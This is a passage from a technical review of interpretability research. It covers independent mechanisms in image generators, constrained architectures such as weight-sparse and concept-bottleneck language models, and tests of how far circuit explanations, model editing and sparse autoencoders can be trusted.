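Stretching a hidden layer is a harder test because later layers have to process the change. Besserve and colleagues trained a β-VAE with four convolutional layers on celebrity photographs. They widened all the activation grids of one layer by a factor of 1.5, ran the rest of the network, and compared the result with the network's usual output widened by the same factor.

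After 10,000 training iterations, stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes apart while each eye kept roughly its original size, as in the ideal toy generator. Stretching a later layer, which encodes finer detail, caused slight vertical artefacts. After 50,000 iterations, these artefacts were worse and resembled the interference patterns of the toy model. The average squared difference from the stretched picture grew with training. Besserve and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer degraded less because it has more channels, which may limit the drift in any one of them.

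They then trained a VAE with the extra step applied at three of the four levels. The distortion grew much less, and at 50,000 iterations the changes to the picture were better localised.

These results are consistent with the theory, but the growing distortion could have another cause. With longer training, later layers may come to rely on finer details of the activations, and stretching would disrupt those details even without any drift towards equal layers. The VAE was also trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's updates, whereas the derivation uses plain stochastic gradient descent. A small change to the algorithm mattered a lot in the toy model, so the derivation can't be assumed to apply to the VAE. The squared difference is also an imperfect measure, because an ideal generator would keep each eye's width the same, so its output would not match a picture stretched as a whole.

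The enforcement result is better evidence, because Besserve and colleagues changed the independence of the layers directly and the distortion fell. Restraining the weights in general might have had the same benefit, and ruling that out would require a comparison with an unrelated penalty of similar strength. They also don't report whether enforcing independence made the VAE's ordinary faces any worse, which a developer would need to know.

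### Decoders and encoders

A layer that is independent of its input in the causal direction usually isn't independent of its input when run backwards. In the four-frequency example, running the second layer backwards means dividing the output (1, 2, 2, 4) by $a$ to recover $b$. The generic ratio in this direction is $2.5/(6.25\times 0.625) = 0.64$, compared with 1 in the forward direction.

Besserve and colleagues looked for this asymmetry in the face VAE by calculating the ratio for every pair of a filter and an activation map. In the decoder, which generates the pictures, the ratios were most often close to 1. In the encoder, which infers the latent variables from a picture, they were much more spread out, especially in layers that handle fine detail.

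This fits the idea that a generator's layers resemble independent mechanisms. The decoder reached these values without enforcement, which is a reason not to overstate the harm from ordinary training. But a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that the decoder has learned the right mechanisms. Random filters would also average a ratio of roughly 1, because they don't favour the frequencies in their input. A comparison with an untrained decoder would show how much of the result comes from training.

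The analysis of the linear model proves that fitting the data perfectly doesn't protect independence and that the optimiser can reduce it. The face experiments suggest that something similar can happen in a small nonlinear generator, and that a simple correction can help for a while. They don't establish that long training generally makes generators less modular.

### Local scores and new combinations

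Drawing more objects than any training picture contained is another kind of extrapolation, and an easier one to measure. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studied it in diffusion models that take a list or grid of object locations as input.

A diffusion model's noise estimate is equivalent to an estimate of the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to make the noisy image more probable. Suppose each condition $c_j$, such as "an object here", controls its own region $M_j$ of the picture, and the regions don't overlap. The pictures are compositional in Bradley's sense if

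$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_K) = p(x_{\text{rest}}\mid \varnothing)\prod_{j=1}^{K} p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no condition. This adapts a definition from *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025).

Bradley proved that this holds if and only if the score is local, meaning that its value at a pixel depends only on the pixels and condition of that pixel's region. If the probability is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and differentiating with respect to a pixel removes the terms for all other regions. This still holds with noise because training adds it to each pixel independently. Conversely, if the score in one region doesn't depend on the pixels in another, the log-probability must be a sum of separate functions, one per region, so the probability is a product.

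The theorem concerns exact scores, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on images of up to three objects will learn a local score. Bradley tested whether this happens on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated images of simple solid objects. One model received a grid marking every object, another received a grid marking only one randomly chosen object, and a third received a list of coordinates.

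Bradley then enforced locality in the two models that had failed to go beyond their training range. The local versions divide the 128-by-128-pixel image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. To denoise a cell, the network receives only the surrounding patch of 40 by 40 pixels, the object locations inside that patch, and the patch's position. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw by a generous criterion. The model had to draw the right number at least half the time and fall no more than two short at least 90 per cent of the time. A dash marks a combination that Bradley did not test.

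| Objects in training pictures | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List | Grid, one marked, local | List, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | – |

Enforcing locality let models draw more objects than they had seen. For example, when trained on single objects, the ordinary model always drew exactly one, while the local version could draw five, although some merged into each other. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole image, the model trained with one marked location failed again, which suggests that locality made the difference rather than some other feature of the patch method.

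With nine locations, the local grid model drew at least nine objects in 65 per cent of images but exactly nine in only 34 per cent. The local list model drew at least nine in 43 per cent, below the stated threshold, and often put objects in the wrong places.

Enforcing independence wasn't always necessary. In this case, complete labels during training had much of the same effect as the special architecture. The model trained with every object labeled reached seven objects with ordinary training and learned a fairly local score. Bradley measured locality by removing one location at a time from the input and calculating how much of the resulting change in the estimate fell at that location and how much at the others. In very noisy images, where the layout takes shape, each location affected mainly its own part of the picture. The two models that failed didn't show this pattern.

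### When the parts are not places in the picture

Locations are a favourable case because they tell the model which region each condition controls. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, point out that this makes Bradley's setting less comparable to ordinary image generation. They trained diffusion models without such spatial information, using images that combined two properties, such as a colour and a number of objects, and left out some of the 100 possible pairs. The more pairs they left out, the worse the models did on those pairs, even with 100,000 training images. New combinations of colours were the easiest and new spatial arrangements the hardest. In a separate test, placing the objects in fixed parts of each training image greatly improved counting, which fits the idea that simpler spatial structure helps.

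*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that training on more combinations helped more than adding images of the same combinations. This may be more practical than changing the architecture when a developer doesn't know which parts should be independent.

Even if the data split into independent parts, a network can fail to learn them accurately enough to recombine. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) tested this on points in a plane in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*. One condition spread the points widely from left to right, another spread them widely up and down, and the task was to combine the two. Because the factors were independent, adding the two scores and subtracting the score of the unconditioned data should give the right answer. The error was 0.11 with exact scores but 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 samples, because the combined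 distribution includes many points that were rare in training. For a combination well inside the training range, the learned scores gave an error of 0.07.

When training pictures of rooms rarely contained both objects, the method sometimes combined a couch with a painting on the wall, but never a couch with a coffee table. Soiffer and colleagues also found that the learned scores were less accurate when they trained a completely separate network for each condition than when one network shared its weights between conditions.

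For text prompts, the independent parts may be features inside the network instead of regions of the image. Bradley looked for such features in the image generator SDXL. Removing a word such as "dog" from a prompt changed the noise estimate by about the same amount at different places in the image, so the word's influence was not local. Inside the network, the changes caused by prompts from the same category, such as two animals, had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for prompts from different categories, such as an animal and an art style. Exact independence between categories would require a similarity of 0, and the gap between same-category and different-category prompts was only slightly larger than in the finished pixels. Bradley describes the SDXL results as merely suggestive. To enforce independence in such a model, developers would first have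 to find or create features that separate the concepts, and the theorem gives no method for doing that.

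## Can large models be built from separable parts, and at what cost?

Developers can choose a model's parts in advance and train the network around them, instead of searching for separable parts in a finished model. The correction for spectral independence did this for the filters of a small VAE. Newer designs, mostly for language models, restrict the steps that produce the output, the number of weights or active neurons, the routes information can take, or the data that trains each part. Each restriction reduces accuracy or requires more computing time or labelled data.

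### Separate steps for shape, texture and background

An early design for images fixed the generation process itself. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) used one network for the shape of an object, one for its texture and one for the background. The shape network outputs a mask $m$, and a fixed formula combines the mask with the texture $f$ and the background $b$:

$$x = m \odot f + (1-m)\odot b.$$

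Each pixel shows the texture where the mask is 1 and the background where it is 0. Each network can receive its own category, so a user could ask for a teapot's shape, a strawberry's texture and a beach background. Changing the background can't alter the teapot, because the background network has no connection to the other two.

The same formula limits what the model can draw. For example, the teapot can't cast a shadow that fits its shape, because the background network doesn't receive the mask. Sauer and Geiger also chose the division between networks rather than having the networks discover it, and they used pretrained models to train each network for its role. They then trained image classifiers on the model's pictures. These classifiers performed better on unusual images and lost only a little accuracy on ordinary ones.

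### Language models with very few weights

Nobody has a comparable formula for text, so a designer of language models may prefer a constraint that doesn't specify the parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

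They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons or single channels, and edges, which are nonzero weights between nodes. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every node outside it was fixed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

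One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer has two relevant neurons. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

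Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens each get 0. The head then puts $e^6/(e^6+9)$, or 98 per cent, of its attention on the opening mark. If the second neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. A person could plausibly also inspect the other 32. Two other circuits, for nested lists and for the type of a variable, have many more outside connections. Gao and colleagues chose all three because they seemed simple, and spent about a day working on each.

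The circuit for nested lists gives better evidence of understanding, because it made an error predictable. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The model should therefore close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

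### The cost of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. Leo Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" in an online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

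Adding more neurons while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved performance and made circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, small networks that translate activations between the two models at each layer. During training, they also ran hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

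In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then gave a single closing mark a much higher probability. A similar edit, which made a line ending in "return True" look as if it began with "while", had a weaker effect. The edits show that researchers can use the sparse model to find useful directions in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

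### Do the small circuits match the model?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories and tested them on three tasks. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. But the circuit search could also find a circuit that the model doesn't use.

Selecting which of a model's thousands of nodes to delete can produce a circuit with a behaviour that the intact model never shows. Drori, for example, searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense as English. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

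Another task used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first person's gender. In the examples used to search for circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the intact model chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were nearly always wrong.

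Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. The search in these tests set deleted nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues used averages instead, which Drori suspects may give better explanation accuracy. Deleting nodes also makes the activations smaller, so the normalisation step magnifies the few that remain, which can make a small circuit look more powerful than it is. When Drori held normalisation at its ordinary values, the circuits became much larger.

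Whether sparsity makes circuits smaller can also depend on whether one counts edges or nodes. A sparse network has fewer connections between any given set of nodes, so its circuits can have fewer edges without having fewer nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted 70 or 90 per cent of the weights in image classifiers and retrained them. The circuits for recognising a class then contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the original circuits, but slightly more nodes. A circuit used 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the main pruned models.

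The weights of these classifiers became more modular by the clustering measure described earlier. At 70 per cent sparsity, their advantage over shuffled weights doubled from 0.27 to 0.54. A developer who looked only at that increase would have expected simpler decisions.

Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so the effect in language models probably doesn't come only from counting edges. Zhang removed weights after training, while Gao and colleagues enforced much higher sparsity during training. Either the timing or the degree of sparsity could explain why only the language models ended up with simpler circuits.

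### Explaining one weight at a time

A search for circuits starts from a task, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead studied when each weight matters. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places.

To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If deleting it everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and keeping it only where the rule applies gives 2.001, the rule has recovered 90 per cent of the effect. They also tried keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule had to recover at least 75 per cent of the effect on the first test and less than 25 per cent on the second. It also had to apply to no more than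 half of the text, to exclude rules such as "always".

| Model | Rule works on the text used to write it | Rule works reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% of weights | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to a sample of nonzero weights in the MLP layers. Sparse training clearly makes single weights easier to explain, but even in the best model, 85 per cent of the sampled weights had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, such as after speech verbs, and not what the weight contributes there or which other weights it works with.

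### Limiting the active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense but limits how many neurons are active. Each MLP in its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active contribute at each token. This is the TopK rule of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), applied to the model's own neurons, so there is no reconstruction error.

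Each neuron's score measures how well a written description of it predicts which texts activate it. Guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 in a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 in a dense model with the same number of neurons.

Its circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95 per cent of the original probability of "eat". When the researchers removed only those 11, 20 per cent of the probability remained. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95 per cent, and the median was 12 neurons.

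The price is width. The sparse model's MLPs are eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 would therefore require MLPs about 2.3 times as wide. This is far cheaper than sparse weights, although the formula comes from very small models. Sparse activations can even save computation, since Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports speedups of more than 20 per cent at billion-parameter scale. Speed was the aim of that work, so it is no evidence that the neurons of such large models are readable.

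A model with known parts is also useful for checking the tools described in earlier sections. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and looked for the closest match to each real neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This supports the use of transcoders in circuit tracing, but both methods missed a good deal even though they were given the right number of features. When the researchers trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, the compression produced superposition, with each dense neuron mixing about 150 of the original neurons.

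The design doesn't restrict attention. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and other institutions, makes attention sparse in a further round of training.

### Two streams instead of one

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream in two, which separates the contributions of attention and the MLPs. Attention writes only to a token stream, which starts as the vectors for the input words, and the MLPs write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Attention computes its weights from the sum of the two streams, and the MLPs take the same sum as input.

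They also restricted mixing between attention heads. A standard layer can combine any number from one head with any number from another. Their recommended version allows only one multiplier for each pair of heads. With two heads holding (1, 2) and (3, 0), the first head's new vector might be 0.5 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 0) = (6.5, 1). With six heads, a person can read a table of 36 multipliers instead of a matrix with 266,256 entries. They tested the restriction on models with 23 to 29 million parameters (the paper gives both figures).

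| Mixing in attention | Mixing in the MLPs | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One multiplier per pair of heads | Unrestricted | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None between heads | Unrestricted | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None between heads | None between heads | 2.62 | 7.9% |

All four models have two streams, so these figures don't include the effect of splitting the stream, which raised the loss by about 3 per cent in a separate comparison. The recommended version's loss is probably about 6 per cent higher than an ordinary transformer's, although the two experiments used different vocabularies and training times.

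Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36 per cent, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent. Kerce and Fox interpret this as functional separation. These increases show that the model uses both streams, but they are not a double dissociation, because two streams that did the same job could give similar numbers.

### Passing the output through named concepts

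Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put their constraint near the end of the network. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by a form of diffusion. Between the transformer and the output scores they inserted a concept module, which makes the score of each candidate token $y$ a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

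Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that belongs to no named concept. Suppose the score for "goal" is 3.0, with 1.8 from football, 0.7 from ambition and 0.5 from the residual. Suppressing football at this step lowers the score to exactly 1.2, and no experiment is needed to know this. Attribution graphs, by contrast, only approximate the effect of a change.

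This needs a great deal of labelled text. Madsen and colleagues built an annotation system with more than 33,000 concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens. To check the labels, they showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well various labels fitted. The system's labels averaged 3.98, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings measure how well the labels fit groups of texts, not whether the model's variable for "football" encodes only football.

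The concept module accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers found a small penalty that stayed fixed across a thousandfold range of computing power, which they describe as a shift in the compute-optimal scaling exponents. Such exponents usually describe how model size and training data should grow with computing power, so this penalty isn't directly comparable to the percentage increases in loss for the Dual-Stream Transformer.

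Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. They don't claim to have made the whole model transparent. The sum explains how the concepts produce a token, but not how the transformer below detected that the text was about football.

### Assigning skills to parts

A mixture-of-experts model already has separate parts. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) treat it as a prominent example of explicit modularity, but one that makes training more complicated. The router, which picks the experts for each token, learns whatever division improves prediction, and a person may not recognise that division. Korznikov and colleagues note that the active units in such models still respond to several unrelated things.

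Experts may specialise better when there are more of them and each is smaller. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) has 262,144 experts per layer, built from shared pieces so that the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Switching off selected experts reduced a model's knowledge of one domain or language while largely preserving its general performance.

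In gradient routing, the developer decides where a skill will be. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let chosen training examples update only a chosen part of the network. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x)\odot\nabla L(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the mask $m(x)$ is 1 for weights that example $x$ may change and 0 for the others. In a small autoencoder for handwritten digits, they sent the updates for 0 to 4 through one half of the code and those for 5 to 9 through the other. The second half alone was then enough to reconstruct the high digits but not the low ones. In language models, they could remove a capability by deleting the part that had learned it. Labelling only some of the relevant examples was enough, but someone has to know before training which capability may need removing.

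*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) uses training to determine where modules are located in a model. It divides the model's weights into groups, such as the weights of one attention head, and gives each group a share in one common module and in a specialised module for each subject area. The shares depend on how training examples from each area would change the group. If the areas would change it in similar directions, its share in the common module increases. Its share in a specialised module increases if that module's area would change the group unusually strongly in its own direction.

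With two areas, the common module's score is the cosine similarity of the two areas' gradients. Each specialised module's score is its area's share of the total gradient size, minus that similarity. The table shows two invented cases.

| Gradient from code | Gradient from law | Common | Code module | Law module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

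In the top row, both areas need the same change, so the common module has the highest score. The code module has the highest score in the bottom row.

Meng and colleagues trained a small model on six artificial tasks and continued training two Qwen3 models on general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. They then removed the specialised modules one at a time and measured the rise in loss.

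| Model | Rise on the module's own area | Average rise on other areas | Own area, random modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

The damage is selective, and CORTEX training does not obviously reduce performance. In most comparisons, CORTEX models had a lower loss than models trained in the ordinary way on the same data. But the damage is also small. A rise of 0.16 in loss means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 15 per cent, so Qwen3-8B without its law module can still predict legal text fairly well. Most of its ability to do so must lie elsewhere, for example in the common module. Damage this small would be enough for studying specialisation, but not for a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge.

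### Scale, price and separation

The strictest designs are the smallest, and the largest ones leave most of the computation unconstrained.

| Design | Scale | Price | Evidence of separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Generative Networks | ImageNet pictures | A division chosen by hand | Shape, texture and background change separately |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Removing a circuit ruins its task |
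| Sparse Transformer | 5 layers | MLPs 8 times as wide | Removing about a dozen neurons weakens one prediction |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | 23 to 29 million parameters | 2.5 to 7.9% higher loss, plus about 3% for the split | Removing either stream raises the overall loss |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Concept labels and 4% of the parameters | Concepts contribute separately to the output score |
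| CORTEX | 32 billion parameters | Labels for each subject area | Removing a module mainly harms its own area |

CORTEX has the most direct evidence in the table because the researchers measured both the intended damage and the side effects in several areas at once. Those areas, such as code and law, differ a good deal in vocabulary, and earlier results on language models suggest that similar subjects would be harder to separate. Only the oldest design in the table generates images, so we can't tell from the newer results what drawbacks the same constraints would have in an image diffusion model.

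### Work in an unconstrained channel

If a design restricts one route and leaves another open, training will use the open one whenever that lowers the loss. An assessor who reads only the restricted route could then miss whatever drives an output, even if nothing has been deliberately hidden.

A model restricted to named concepts would lose any information those concepts don't cover, so designers often add a side channel to preserve accuracy. Steerling-8B's residual is an open route of this kind. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, the open route is attention. Even the version with no mixing between heads computes its attention patterns from all heads and both streams, so information from one head can still influence what another head copies. In CORTEX, the open route is the common module.

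A named concept can also leak information that its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the output would be exactly correct, but its label would still be misleading. Weight-sparse models have a milder form of this problem. Some of their nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, so a label that describes only when a node is active is incomplete.

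One remedy, used in Steerling-8B, is to report how much of each output score comes from the residual. An assessor can then see when the named concepts leave much of a score unexplained, but not when a concept encodes more than its name describes.

Another approach is to make the side channel's directions perpendicular to those of the named concepts. But two perpendicular directions can carry the same number, as in the activations (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the side channel could still duplicate "sports". The survey of interpretable designs describes a stronger method, used in a model called CB-LLM, in which adversarial training makes the concepts unrecoverable from the side channel. This addresses the duplication, but only for concepts on the list and only as far as the adversary can detect them.

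Interventions can test whether the separation has worked. If someone sets the "sports" variable to zero and the model still writes about football, information about sport is reaching the output by another route. Removing the side channel while keeping "sports" fixed would show which abilities depend on that channel. To test for leakage inside a concept, researchers could compare texts that are equally about sport but differ in gender. If the "sports" variable alone is enough to tell them apart, it also encodes gender and its label is incomplete.

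## How far can these explanations be trusted when a model is assessed?

Suppose a company finds a feature in its image generator that seems to make it depict engineers as men. Before relying on that feature, the company needs to know whether it accounts for the bias, whether the bias remains without it, and whether the same holds for prompts outside the original experiment. The company should also ask whether counting the men and women in a thousand generated pictures of engineers would have been enough.

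### Four tests

Arora and colleagues tested their verb-agreement circuits against two requirements. They kept only the named part to see whether it was sufficient, and removed only that part to see whether it was necessary.

A part of a model can be sufficient for a behavior but not necessary for it, or the reverse. Suppose two parts of a language model, A and B, each output 1 when the prompt mentions France, and removing a part sets its output to 0. If the model answers "Paris" whenever their sum is at least 1, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B's output alone is enough. If the sum has to reach 2, A is necessary but not sufficient, because the model needs both outputs.

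In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite weight matrices as products of two sparse matrices. Their circuits are therefore part of an approximate copy of the model, as are circuits made of transcoder features. Because a circuit could score well by matching a poor copy, they compare two methods only if both copies predict text about equally well before anything is removed.

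An explanation should also predict new cases. Yan and colleagues choose units on one set of examples and score them on another, which is a good start. But an explanation that is right on all of 40 new examples could still be wrong up to about 7 per cent of the time, by the usual 95 per cent limit. That limit applies only to examples of the same kind. Drori's pronoun circuits, for example, stopped working when both people in the sentence had the same gender.

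Finally, an explanation should do better than simpler alternatives, such as a random group of neurons, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a sentence added to the prompt. Several of the most damaging results below come from this comparison.

### Locating a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps in changing that fact. It used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

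To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and calculates how much of the lost probability comes back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

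If copying some layers raises the probability to 0.462, those layers have a tracing effect of 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a rank-one weight edit, to insert a false answer at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change.

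Tracing may have failed to predict ROME's editing success partly because there was little variation to predict. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success, so ROME's high scores probably aren't the whole explanation.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tests a variant of editing that is closer to tracing. In this variant, called Fact Forcing, the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise, much as tracing does. Tracing results then had some connection with editing success, but using them to choose a layer still worked less well than always editing the same early-to-middle layer. This makes sense in a network where every layer adds to a running total, because an edit to an earlier or later layer can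 override a fact that another layer normally supplies.

Later work questioned the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a model produces a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a model, and found that edits at random places could work as well as retraining the full model. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the edited part can control the behaviour, but poor evidence that it normally produces it. The "California" swap in the Dallas experiment is stronger evidence, because researchers could predict the new answer, Sacramento, from the circuit before making the change.

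### Features that respond and features that act

Steering allows a direct comparison with simple methods. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested ways of detecting concepts in text and of steering two Gemma 2 language models towards them. They rated each steered answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

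Asking for a concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to subtract the average activations on text without it from the average on text with it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at either task.

Part of the problem was how researchers chose the features. They usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a concept may not make the model produce it, as Xu and colleagues note in discussing work by Arad and colleagues (2025). A feature could be active on the word "Paris" and mainly make the model add a comma. Arad and colleagues gave each feature one score for how well it captured patterns in the input and another for its effect on the output. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding features with little effect on the output made SAE steering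 two to three times as effective, which brought it close to methods trained on labelled examples.

This is a good defence of SAEs, but it also confirms that the usual labels can mislead. Someone who sees a feature labelled "deception" switch on learns something about what the model has detected, but perhaps nothing about what it will do. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Researchers could use these connections to screen features before testing them one by one.

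A prompt can make a model write about Paris, but it can't reveal a concept that the assessor hasn't thought of. SAEs don't need a list of concepts in advance, so they may still help the assessor find things to investigate, despite their poor steering scores.

### Good scores on random networks

If a method finds equally convincing features in a network that has learned nothing, its scores can't be evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations of the trained and randomized models.

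A language model then wrote a description of each feature. To score the description, the researchers marked words in some texts and asked a language model which markings matched the feature's real activity. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave the same word a new random vector each time it appeared.

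A random network has describable features because it still gives the same word the same starting vector, and much of that information survives the later layers. For example, a feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is very easy to describe and can appear without training the network.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

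$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the activity that falls on word $w$. (The choice of logarithm only sets the unit.) A feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

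The experiment therefore undermines the description score more than it undermines the SAEs. Heap and colleagues say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and models trained on chess also found clear differences between trained and random networks. The gap was also larger in the smaller Pythia models.

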